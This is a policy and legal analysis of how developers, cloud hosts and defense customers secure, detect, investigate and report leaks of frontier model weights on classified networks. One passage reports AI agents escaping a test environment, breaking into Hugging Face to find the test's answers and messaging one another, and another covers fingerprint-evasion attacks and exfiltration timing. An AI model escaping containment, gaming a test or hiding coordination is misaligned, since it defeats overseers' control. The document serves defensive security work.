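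The deadline should run from the day the fix becomes public, because attackers can then study the fix to find the flaw. The public advisory on the container flaw came 46 days after the report to Nvidia. If a classified site had then taken 60 days to patch, its servers would have remained vulnerable until September 19, more than three months after the report.

### How far classified versions lag

The Department of War wants new models sooner. In its AI strategy of January 9, 2026, the department ordered its digital and AI office to arrange for the latest models to be "deployed within 30 days of public release" and made this a primary criterion for buying models (Department of War, 2026).

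Earlier deployments took much longer. The table compares each model's public release with its first reported availability on a classified network.

| Model | Public release | Reported on a classified network | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | May 2024 | 14 months |
| Claude 3 | March 2024 | November 2024 | 8 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2025 | 8 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 months |

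The gaps seem to be shrinking, but four cases on different networks are weak evidence of a trend. Some of these models may also have been running before anyone announced them. All four came before the January order, so they don't show whether the department is meeting its target.

The target is also hard to apply to a model with no public release, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says Anthropic based it on feedback from its government customers. The department would have to decide which public model's release started the 30 days.

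### Speed and influence

Fast updates from the developer fix known flaws sooner, but they also give the developer more opportunities to change a system the military depends on. If the customer tests and approves every update slowly, the developer has less influence, but known flaws stay unpatched longer.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told agencies to adopt the most advanced models rapidly and close the gap with the models available to the public. He also told them to make sure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system the military depends on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". This rules out silent updates by the developer, the host or the chipmaker. The memorandum doesn't define "materially", so it isn't clear whether every driver patch needs approval.

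Speed and control conflict less than they appear to. A repair to the Container Toolkit closes a route to the weights without giving the developer new influence over the model's answers, whereas new weights give the developer a great deal of influence but seldom close a route that a thief could use. The customer could therefore approve routine patches to firmware and inference servers in advance, with a short deadline and a quick test, and reserve its slow, careful approval for new weights. Because a patch could be malicious, the host should still check signatures and try each patch on a few machines first.

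The department's January strategy has the wrong priorities. It sets a 30-day target for new models but no deadline for patches. It also creates a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute, which could include some of the tests on new models. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But according to the California court, the government relied on tests of new weights to catch a "poisoned" version of Claude. The D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates as part of the danger, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

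The safety stack is the hardest layer to assign, because OpenAI claims full discretion over it. If OpenAI writes a classifier that blocks requests the old one allowed, the government could call that a material modification and refuse to install it. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI decides what to offer and the department decides what to put into service, but then OpenAI's discretion over a running system is quite limited. A classifier that only sends alerts should be easier to agree on, because it can't stop an operation.

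### Who deletes the old weights

Old versions of the weights accumulate unless they are deleted. The 20-server site described earlier had 24 copies of the weights that would survive a power failure. If it received a new version every month and deleted nothing, it could have 288 such copies after a year. The transfers leave more copies, such as a file that a filter set aside for inspection. NSPM-11 also calls for "joint AI data and model exchanges" across several networks, which could spread old versions further.

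The host should delete the old version, because it runs the storage and knows where the backups are. The customer has to say when the host may start, since it decides when it no longer needs the old version for a rollback. The developer can't do either job without access, but it can require a deletion deadline in the contract, such as 30 days after the new version goes into full service. NSPM-11 and the department's January strategy don't assign deletion to anyone.

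The agency may have good reason to keep one old version. If the model gave bad advice during an operation, investigators might need the same weights to find out why. One encrypted offline copy would be enough, and opening it could require approval from both the agency and the developer.

If each version has its own key, the key holder can destroy the old version's key once the rollback period ends, without affecting the model in service. After deleting the files, the host should send the developer a signed record of which version it deleted, from which systems and when.

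## Who detects and investigates a suspected leak

Copying a weight file leaves the original in place, so the developer, the host and the customer can detect a theft only from traces of the copying, or from the stolen copy if it turns up. Most of the traces are in the host's logs, while the developer is most likely to recognize the copy.

### The signals and who sees them

| Signal | What would look suspicious | Who normally sees it |
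|---|---|---|
| Key use | A key released to an unfamiliar machine, or with no restart scheduled | Whoever runs the key manager |
| File reads | A program or person reading the whole weight file without a known reason | Host |
| Memory access | An unexplained crash file, a debugging session or a failed attestation | Host, and whoever runs the verifier |
| Outbound transfers | A long, steady flow of data from the servers that hold the weights | Host; customer on its own network |
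| Removable media | A drive connected or carried out without a record | The site's security staff |
| A copy elsewhere | An unknown service or download that behaves like the model | Developer, intelligence agencies or the public |

A single signal usually has an innocent explanation. Backups read whole files every night, and servers often save their memory after a crash. But if a server with no scheduled restart gets the key, reads the whole weight file and then sends out a similar amount of data, someone should investigate immediately.

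To notice that pattern, one team has to see the key manager's records, the storage logs and the network logs together. The host is the obvious choice, but one of its own administrators could be the thief. The host should therefore send each log entry immediately to a second system that the customer controls and the host's administrators can't edit. Even then, a technician who attaches a device to a server's memory may leave no log entry, so the evidence would be a broken seal, camera footage or a door-access record.

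The developer may see very little evidence of a leak. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found, for example, that Anthropic can't read the risk scores that Claude Gov records for prompts. Those scores wouldn't reveal a copied weight file, so a developer would learn more from a regular report of decryption key releases, reads of the weight file and total outbound data.

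### How long a theft takes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection speed gives the time needed to copy it out. The last column shows the time for a copy a tenth of the size, because RAND advises planning for a thief who settles for one.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full model | Copy a tenth of the size |
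|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| One gigabyte per day | 1,000 days | 100 days |

On the fastest connection, even a good alarm would not prevent a serious loss. If staff cut the connection one minute after the transfer began, the thief would already have 75 gigabytes, or three-quarters of the smaller copy. At 100 megabits per second, a team that reviewed its logs every morning might discover the theft only after it was complete. Under the daily cap, the same team would have months to discover the theft before the thief had a full copy.

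A cap of one gigabyte per day would barely affect a model that answers in text. A gigabyte is roughly 170 million words, so 10,000 users could each receive about 17,000 words a day. Backups are much larger, and if a site exempts them from the cap, a thief could use the backup channel to send out the weights. The cap also has to cover all the servers together. If each of 20 servers had its own one-gigabyte cap, a thief who used them all could take the full model in 50 days and the smaller copy in five.

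A slow theft can last longer than a site keeps its logs. If a site deleted its logs after 30 days, investigators who discovered a theft of one gigabyte per day would have records of only 3% of a full copy. The site should therefore keep daily totals of outgoing data, which take up almost no space, for as long as it holds the model.

These limits do not apply to portable drives. At one gigabyte per second, someone could copy the whole model to a portable drive in about 17 minutes, and the network monitors would not record it. On an air-gapped network, this may be the easiest way to steal the weights, so the host should disable unused ports and security staff should record every drive that enters or leaves.

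Staff still need a way to export logs. They could use write-once DVDs, which hold 4.7 gigabytes each, so a thief would need more than 200 to steal a terabyte. They should also check the contents before release, because an encrypted archive labeled as logs could contain part of a model.

### The 2023 theft of government email

The best public precedent for dividing detection between a host and a government customer is the theft of email from Microsoft's cloud in May and June 2023. Hackers linked to China broke into mailboxes that included those of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of government and private experts, reports that the breach affected 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. The hackers stole about 60,000 emails from the State Department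 alone.

Microsoft held the key that made this possible. Its systems used the key, created in 2016, to sign digital tokens proving that a user had logged in, so anyone with a copy could forge them. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open government ones. Microsoft had intended to retire the key in March 2021. That year it stopped replacing such keys altogether, after the manual process was linked to a major outage, and it had no alert for active keys that were too old.

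Microsoft also controlled the logs and charged extra for the most important one, which recorded access to items in each mailbox. The State Department had paid for that log and had written its own alert, "Big Yellow Taxi", to detect unusual access. The alert went off on June 16. It had produced false alarms before, but the department's analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

Microsoft hadn't noticed the intrusion. It first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or compromised users' devices, and didn't discover the forged tokens until June 26. British investigators, following Microsoft's early advice, spent two days needlessly collecting victims' devices.

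The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on June 23 that it was a victim too. Microsoft first told it that the hackers had broken in on June 21, but logs later showed access on June 6. Commerce couldn't fully check the earlier period itself because it hadn't bought the premium license, and Microsoft had never collected the missing records. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud providers include basic audit logs at no extra charge.

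By the end of the review in March 2024, Microsoft had considered 46 theories and still didn't know how the hackers had obtained the key. It had published a likely explanation in September 2023, involving a file saved after a system crash, but soon realized that it had no evidence the key was ever in such a file. Microsoft took six months to correct the statement.

The State Department succeeded because it had the logs and knew which programs normally opened its mailboxes. With hosted weights, the developer usually knows what normal access looks like, but the host has the logs. The contract should therefore specify, before the model arrives, what the host will log and who will receive those logs, because they can't be created retroactively.

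After Microsoft revoked the stolen key, its own systems no longer used it, so any further attempt to use the key had to be hostile. These attempts helped investigators trace what the hackers had done. A retired key for model weights could help investigators in the same way if the key manager kept recording the requests it refused.

### The Hugging Face breach

In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which was not a weight theft, the victim and the AI developer each held part of the evidence. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack to its own test. By the time the two security teams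 made contact, Hugging Face had begun containing the damage and reconstructing the attack, according to OpenAI (2026).

In its later technical report, OpenAI describes how the two companies connected their investigations on July 20. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an account that the agents had used on another company's storage service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. On a classified network, the host might need the customer's permission to share a server name, which could delay a match like this.

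OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test. A host that collects every signal in the table could still miss a theft if the person who reads the alert doesn't understand it.

### Containing a leak and keeping the evidence

Suppose the key manager in a Secret cloud region shows that a server with no scheduled restart received the key to the weights, and a portable drive is missing from the site's inventory. The host should disconnect the server from the network but leave it on, because its memory may hold the only trace of an intruder's program. Security staff should stop anyone from taking drives out, and the key holder should refuse the key to any new machine. If isolating the server would interrupt an operation, the customer has to decide whether to isolate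 it.

Counterintelligence officers may prefer to leave a suspect alone for a few days to learn who else is involved. At one gigabyte per day, the suspect would copy 0.3% of a one-terabyte model in three days, but a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would allow the whole model to be copied in 13 minutes. The parties should agree in advance that investigators may wait only where an enforced cap limits the loss and exit searches prevent the suspect from leaving with a drive.

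The host also has to find every copy the suspect could have reached. This can be difficult even for a developer on its own systems. OpenAI reports that it had locked down the weights of the models related to the Hugging Face breach by July 23, but later found another version from the same family and shut it down on July 29.

Investigators need exact copies of the server's memory and drives before anyone reinstalls its software. Those copies may include decrypted weights and Secret prompts, so someone should sign for each copy and account for it afterward. The host should also pause automatic log deletion and the destruction of old drives, since a drive due to be destroyed could be the one the thief used.

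### Who leads the investigation

Several government bodies could claim a role in the investigation. The customer agency controls the system and can order it shut down. If the suspect is in the military, counterintelligence agents from the suspect's service would normally be involved. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees security at cleared contractors, including a cloud host. The FBI leads most espionage investigations inside the United States and also investigates the theft of trade secrets.

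The legal status of the weights affects how investigators treat the developer. A model trained on commercial data may not be classified, even if it runs on a Secret network. If investigators treat the case as theft of a trade secret, the developer is the victim and has an obvious reason to be involved. If they treat it as espionage against the government, the developer may be only a witness, or a suspect, because the leak could have come from its own offices.

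The 2023 email case shows how agencies can share the work. CISA collected and distributed technical information, the FBI helped identify the hackers, and NSA helped the State Department confirm the intrusion. CISA and the FBI separately analyzed a copy of a server the hackers had rented. On a Secret network, NSA and the defense department's security teams would probably do more of CISA's work.

The agencies also depended on Microsoft. The FBI told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the company was critically important to understanding the attack, and CISA couldn't fully reproduce it without the stolen key. Microsoft delayed contacting CISA because it wanted to be more certain of its findings. A host that suspects a theft might hesitate for the same reason while the thief continues to copy the weights.

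A few cleared employees of the developer could tell investigators whether a pattern of reads matches a normal restart, and whether a recovered file is a complete model or a useless fragment. But even with a clearance, they need the agency's permission to see the evidence, and what they may tell their own managers is a separate problem.

Asking questions informally could get a developer into trouble. In his memo against Anthropic, Emil Michael complained that the company's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the complaint referred to one executive's comment to a software vendor, and that Amodei had confirmed the company had no objection to the use. A developer might raise similar suspicion by calling a contractor to ask whether its weights were safe. The contract should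 name someone at the agency whom the developer may ask.

The developer and the host each have an interest in finding that the leak happened somewhere else, so neither should decide what the investigation covers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of July 7 to 13 in the Hugging Face incident. The agents had already begun leaving messages for one another in May. On a classified network, the agency should set the scope, unless one of its employees is a suspect, in which case the FBI would be a better choice.

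### Working out which copy leaked

If a stolen copy appears, investigators can start with its version and format. If only three sites received that version, they can narrow the search to those sites and the developer. They can narrow it further only if the developer made each site's copy slightly different.

The leak of a Mistral model in 2024 is the closest public example. An anonymous user posted the model online, and Mistral blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of its early access customers". *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) uses the case to explain why proving ownership isn't enough. A fingerprint shared by every copy would show that the model was Mistral's but not which customer had leaked it.

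Their method marks each copy with its own code. It works on models that contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The developer trains a set of small add-ons once and merges a different combination into each customer's weights. When someone enters a secret phrase, the add-ons push the router toward a particular group of experts, and that group represents one digit of the code. In one example, the code has eight digits with six possible values each, so 48 add-ons could produce about 1.7 million codes.

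In their own tests on five models, Liu and colleagues identified the right customer with up to 100% accuracy when they could inspect the weights, and with at least 98.8% accuracy when they could see only the model's output probabilities. But they assume that the thief can't afford to retrain the model on a large scale, which may not be true of a foreign intelligence service. Such a thief might also keep the copy on a private network, where the developer couldn't test it.

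Earlier fingerprints did badly against deliberate attacks. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) attacked ten methods that identify a model by its answers to secret questions, in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* They blocked every check for eight of the methods, and 94% and 65% of the checks for the other two. One simple attack discards the model's most likely opening words, because a fingerprinted model gives its secret answer an unusually high probability. These results concern a thief who lets outsiders use the model but not inspect it, so investigators who recover the weight file should have a better chance of identifying the model.

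The mark also has to be in the weights. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) explains that a watermark that the developer's software adds while generating text may be missing from a stolen model's output, because the thief can run the model with different software. Even a mark in the weights can weaken if the thief trains the model further, compresses it or merges it with another. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists all three as threats.

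Thieves with copies from several sites can compare them to look for fingerprints. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) considers a group of hosts that refuse to answer any question on which their copies disagree, since the disagreement probably reveals a fingerprint. Against three such hosts, the proposed defense was nearly perfect only with more than about 2,000 fingerprints in total, or roughly 500 in each copy.

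Even a mark that survives cannot identify the thief. *ZK-Trace* (2026), on models that several organizations train together, states that its method can't distinguish a leak by the server that issued a copy from a leak by the recipient. The same problem applies here if the developer keeps a duplicate of each marked copy. All the copies at one site would normally share a mark too, whether on a server, a backup or a failed drive. Investigators would still need the key records, storage logs and drive inventory to find out who took one.

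A government customer might object to the marks themselves. Liu and colleagues' proposed method relies on a secret phrase that changes how the model works internally, which could revive the defense department's fear of a "poisoned" model. The developer should therefore disclose the mark before delivery and give the customer's testers the marked copy rather than a standard one. It could also leave a sealed record of the phrases and codes with an independent party, so that after a leak it couldn't change its account of which site had which copy.

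## Who must notify whom when weights are exposed

If a host finds that someone may have copied a model's weights, it may have to report to several government bodies, sometimes within minutes. The main American reporting rules don't require the host to tell the developer. Governments wrote most of these rules to protect their own data or the public, so the duty to report often depends on whether an incident exposed an agency's files or hurt someone, and a thief can copy weights without doing either.

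### Defense contracts

The defense department's purchasing rules, known as DFARS, contain two clauses on cyber incidents, and the one for cloud services fits stolen weights better. That clause, *252.239-7010 Cloud Computing Services* (2023), requires a contractor to report to the department "all cyber incidents" related to the service. A cyber incident is an action taken through computer networks that compromises a system or the information on it, or that could harm either. A compromise includes the possible "copying of information to unauthorized media". These definitions cover any information, not only the government's, so an unauthorized copy of a developer's weights would probably count.

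The clause sets no deadline in hours, so any such limit has to come from DISA's requirements or the rest of the contract. It also covers only what someone does through a network. A technician who plugs a portable drive directly into a server might not be covered, although other security rules would probably apply.

A contractor that discovers an incident must preserve images of the affected systems and the relevant monitoring data for at least 90 days after reporting it. If the department asks, the contractor must also provide anything else needed for a forensic analysis. A contractor that buys cloud services from another company must include the same clause in the subcontract. If Palantir sold the department a model that ran on AWS, AWS would therefore have its own duty to report.

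The other clause, DFARS *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), has a firm deadline of 72 hours from discovery. But it applies to contractors' unclassified systems that hold controlled defense information, so an incident confined to a Secret cloud region would not trigger it. The department kept the clause when it recently reorganized its cybersecurity rules, according to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*.

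The 72-hour clause could apply to a theft from the developer's own offices. If a model trained for the department counted as controlled defense information, and someone stole it from the developer's unclassified network, the developer would have three days to tell the department. A similar deadline may soon cover other agencies' contractors. *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Framework as Part of Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* describes a proposed change to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government-wide purchasing rules, that would have contractors report incidents involving controlled unclassified information (CUI) within 72 hours of discovery.

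Information about an incident mostly moves up the chain of contracts. Under the 72-hour clause, a subcontractor that reports to the department must give the report number to the company that hired it. A developer that held the main contract and hired the host would get that number. If the host or an integrator held the main contract and the developer was its supplier, the developer would get nothing under this provision.

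Under DFARS, the department may release some of what it learns to organizations that could help diagnose or contain an incident. The developer of a stolen model would be an obvious choice, but the department doesn't have to share the information.

The cloud clause might delay a host that wanted to warn the developer. The host may use "Government-related data" only to run the service, unless the contracting officer approves another use in writing. The term means information the host creates or obtains by storing or processing government data, so it could cover logs that mix reads of the weight file with reads of agency documents. If the developer asked for those logs, the host would have to tell the contracting officer about the request. A short, unclassified warning that an extra copy of the weights exists should not contain any government-related data, so the host could probably send it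 without waiting.

### Cleared contractors

Companies with facility clearances have further duties under 32 CFR Part 117, the federal security rules for contractors doing classified work. They must report any loss or suspected compromise of classified information to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency or whichever other agency oversees their clearance. They must also promptly tell the FBI about possible espionage or sabotage at any of their sites. Cleared defense contractors must immediately report cyber incidents on their systems that the Defense Department has approved for classified information.

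The duty to report lost classified information depends on what the thief took. Commercial weights may be unclassified even on a Secret network, so their theft alone would not usually require a report. The duty to report a cyber incident depends on the affected system, so it could apply to stolen weights even if no classified file was involved, provided the department had approved the host's system under these rules.

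The host has to judge whether to call the FBI. An unexplained file could come from a spy or from an engineer who forgot to delete a test copy. A missing drive or a login from a dismissed employee's account would make espionage much more plausible, and the host should report either without waiting for proof.

### FedRAMP and federal agencies

FedRAMP's new incident rules for unclassified services have some of the shortest deadlines in government. *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026) requires a provider at Class D, the level that replaced High, to send its first report within 15 minutes of identifying a serious reportable incident and within an hour for a less serious one. If the provider hasn't promptly estimated the damage, it must assume the worst and meet the 15-minute deadline. After the first report, the provider must send updates until it resolves the incident, as often as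 every three hours for serious incidents.

An incident is reportable only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. A note to the definition in FedRAMP (2026) limits federal customer data to data that federal agencies own. The proposed definition seemed to cover a licensed model that an agency had uploaded, but the note probably excludes it because the developer still owns the weights. A provider that lost a frontier model might therefore have nothing to report, whereas a Class D provider that exposed a few of an agency's draft press releases would have to report it within an hour.

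The rules they replace are broader. FedRAMP's *Incident Communication* requires providers to report, within one hour, suspected or confirmed incidents that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of "assets or services" in their cloud offering. That includes a model offered as a service. The provider must notify affected customers, the agencies' security contacts and FedRAMP, and in many cases CISA. A developer that rented the machines itself might also count as an affected customer.

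Providers with older certifications must adopt the new rules by January 1, 2027, with a grace period for the incident rules until June 1, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). The new rules give agencies faster warnings about their own data, but may not require providers to report a theft of weights that was reportable in 2026.

The agency also has reporting duties. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) defines an incident as something that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates security policy. The theft of weights from an agency's system would qualify. Civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, normally within an hour of their security team identifying them. An agency must also tell Congress within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that an incident is "major".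 For national security systems, including the Secret networks discussed here, reports go through defense or intelligence channels instead of CISA. FISMA doesn't require the agency to notify the company that owns the stolen software.

### Critical infrastructure and listed companies

A federal rule that could cover both hosts and developers is not yet in force. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 directs CISA to require reports from companies in important sectors. CISA sent its final rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and it was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form that month, but using it remains voluntary for companies unless another rule applies.

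Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, a company would have 72 hours to tell CISA after it reasonably believed a substantial incident had occurred. A substantial loss of confidentiality could count as such an incident, whoever owned the information. This definition would cover stolen weights better than FedRAMP's rules do, but CISA could still change it in response to complaints that the proposal was too broad. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) lists information technology and the defense industrial base among the covered sectors and gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The rule also has exceptions for companies that report to another agency with which CISA shares information.

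Publicly traded companies must also disclose material cybersecurity incidents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay, then disclose it within four business days of deciding that it is, although the government can postpone publication for national security reasons. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that this duty will continue alongside CIRCIA.

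A host owes this duty to investors rather than to a government customer, though a developer could read the filing like anyone else. But the host would judge the incident by the effect on its own business. The theft of a developer's model might ruin the developer but be too small to matter to the shareholders of Microsoft or Amazon. The host might also want to keep the incident quiet, because a filing could worry the other companies whose models it stores.

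### Frontier AI laws

Laws written for frontier AI mention weights directly, but the three American state laws require a report only after the exposure has caused harm. California's SB 53 has the narrowest definition of a reportable incident. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy in a database of AI laws, counts "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident.

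A shorter deadline of 24 hours for telling an appropriate authority applies to the developer if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But under California's wording, a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only once someone has died or been hurt. A developer that learned a terrorist group had stolen its model but not yet used it would apparently have no duty to report the theft.

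A theft could also become reportable under SB 53 if it leads to harm from a catastrophic risk, which includes certain incidents that cause more than a billion dollars in damage. If a stolen model carried out a cyberattack on that scale without meaningful human oversight, the developer might have to report the attack, possibly months after the theft, even if nobody was hurt.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original, broader version covered stolen weights if the theft showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if the harm had not yet happened. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes the final duty as covering unauthorized access to weights that causes harm.

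New York's law differs from California's mainly in how quickly developers must report an incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, compares New York's 72-hour deadline with California's 15 days. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that investigates slowly could therefore delay the start of its deadline.

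Illinois leaves less room for that, because the 72 hours under SB 315 begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The reports go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* uses the same phrase about weights as California's law, and according to McDermott's summary, the duty also depends on what results from the exposure. Large developers' duties begin on January 1, 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

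A developer that has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report serious cybersecurity breaches involving its model to the EU's AI Office. These include "(self-)exfiltration of model weights"; the "self-" prefix covers a model that copies itself out. The first report is due within five days of the developer learning of the breach, even if nobody has been injured.

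| Law or code | Must harm follow the exposure of weights? | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes, death or bodily injury | Developer to Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Developer to state regulators | 72 hours from determination | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, probably as in California | Developer to attorney general and emergency management agency | 72 hours from reasonable belief | January 2028 |
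| EU code of practice | No, but the breach must be serious | Developer that has signed to the AI Office | 5 days from awareness | In use since August 2025 |

A warning is most useful before anyone has used the stolen weights, so the EU code is better than the states' approach in this respect. There is still a reasonable case for the states' approach, because a state emergency office can't do much about a stolen file and might not want a report on every suspicious login. The EU code's effect on a classified American deployment is also uncertain. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, so a version made only for American agencies might be outside the code. If the same model were also sold in Europe, its theft would be harder to exclude.

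All four also put the duty on the developer. If neither the host nor the customer tells the developer about a theft, its deadlines may never begin.

### An unexplained copy on a Secret network

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, December 14, 2026, an engineer at a cloud provider finds a second full copy of a model's weights on a storage node in the provider's IL6 region. The backup system didn't create the copy, and nobody approved it. According to the logs, someone created it over the network three days earlier. Nobody has touched any government documents or prompts, and there is no sign yet that the copy has left the building.

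In this scenario, the weights are also unclassified, and the provider holds a defense contract that includes the cloud clause. The developer supplied the model through an integrator and has no contract with the provider.

| Deadline if the duty applied | Possible report | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 a.m. Monday | Host to FedRAMP and affected agencies | No. The new rules cover unclassified services and agency-owned data |
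| Immediately | Host to the defense department, under 32 CFR Part 117 | Probably, if the department approved the system under those rules |
| No fixed number of hours | Host to the defense department, under the cloud clause | Probably, because someone may have made an unauthorized copy |
| Promptly | Host to the FBI | Only if the evidence points to possible espionage |
| 9 a.m. Thursday | Host to the defense department, under the 72-hour clause | No. The system is classified |
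| 9 a.m. Thursday | Host to CISA, under CIRCIA | No. The rule isn't in force |
| Friday, if the host decided on Monday that the incident was material | Listed host to investors, on Form 8-K | Only if the incident is material to the host |
| Five days after the developer learns of it | Developer to the EU's AI Office | Not yet. The developer doesn't know, and the copy may not have left |
| 15 days after the developer discovers it | Developer to California | No. Nobody has been hurt |
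| None | Host or customer to the developer | Only if a contract requires it |

The cloud clause gives the host its clearest duty, but the host's lawyers might argue that an extra file on an approved storage node is not on "unauthorized media". The better reading is that the host should report, because the definition of compromise also covers unauthorized disclosure and violations of a system's security policy. If the host sent its report that Monday, it would have to keep the images and monitoring data until at least March 14, 2027.

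The customer's security staff would probably also have to report an incident on a national security system through their own chain of command. Those reports might not reach the integrator, and the cloud clause would not require the integrator to pass them on to the developer.

Small changes to the facts would change the deadlines. If the copied folder also held Secret prompts, the host would have to report a suspected compromise of classified information. If the node were in an unclassified Class D region and the folder held an agency's documents, the new FedRAMP rules would give the host 15 minutes or an hour to report. If the node were in that region but the folder held no agency documents, the FedRAMP report would be optional under those rules. A provider still following the older rules would probably have to report within an hour, since the weights belonged to a service it offered.

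If evidence emerged on Wednesday that the copy had reached a foreign server, the case for calling the FBI would be much stronger, and the EU duty might apply once the developer knew. California's duty would still not apply, and New York's and Illinois's would not apply even if those laws were already in effect. No one would have been required to tell the developer, though it could have lost a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

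### Telling the developer

The evidence therefore suggests that notice duties are owed mainly to governments, and that a developer has to rely on its contracts to be notified. The SEC's rule is an exception because it requires disclosure to investors. NIST's control enhancement on informing suppliers, IR-6(3), may give a developer another route to notice besides its contracts. But NIST wrote it for supply chain problems, and a host could argue that a theft of weights from its own server didn't involve a fault in the model.

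Under FedRAMP, a provider notifies the affected federal bodies and posts updates for "all necessary parties", which FedRAMP says may include others under agreements the provider has made. A host could agree to include the developer among these parties. The updates would cover only incidents that were already reportable, so the developer would still need a separate promise from the host about thefts involving only weights.

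Other areas of law already require one company to warn another whose data it holds. Under California's data breach law, a business that keeps personal information it doesn't own must notify the owner immediately after discovering a breach. The EU's data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for another to report a breach to the other company without undue delay. These duties don't cover model weights, which aren't normally treated as personal information, but a legislature could adapt the duties to cover them. The adapted law would need an exception or a separate channel for classified details.

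Notice can come late even when a government is waiting for it. OpenAI learned in August 2026 of an incident involving a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and told the Australian government on September 10, between 10 and 40 days later. Even the shortest possible delay was longer than New York's 72-hour deadline or the EU code's five-day deadline.

In the Medicare case, the information went from a developer to a government, and no leak of weights was involved. The dates alone don't show that OpenAI broke a rule. It may have spent the time confirming what had happened, as Microsoft did before it contacted CISA in 2023. But the case suggests that goodwill and a government's importance don't guarantee a quick warning. A developer waiting to hear from a host would usually have less influence than a national government, so it has more reason to put a deadline in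 writing.

Under the contract, the notice period should start when the host or customer finds a copy, key release or read of the weight file that it can't explain. Waiting for proof of theft would take too long, and requiring notice of every odd log entry would send the developer too many false alarms. The host could have 24 hours to look for an innocent explanation. If it found none, it would have to notify the developer, even if it was still investigating. If it found strong evidence of theft sooner, it should notify the developer at once.

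The notice could be short. The developer needs to know which version was exposed, when, whether the copy was encrypted and whether anyone has obtained the key. The agency should approve this format before the model arrives, so the host doesn't have to negotiate with a contracting officer during an emergency. The contract should also name cleared contacts at all three organizations and specify what the host may send if some details are classified.

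Every contract in the chain linking the developer to whoever runs the machines has to include the same duty to notify. A promise from Palantir would not bind AWS unless Palantir had obtained a matching promise from AWS. If the model ran in an agency's own building, the agency would have to make the promise itself, because its staff would be the first to see the evidence. Compensation for a late warning is a separate matter for those contracts, but without a stated deadline the developer would struggle to show that the warning was late.

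## What a developer may say about a classified incident

Even if a contract requires the host to tell the developer about a leak, the developer may not be free to repeat what it learns. Some of the facts may be classified, and the developer's contracts may also restrict what it can say about unclassified facts.

### Which facts the government can classify

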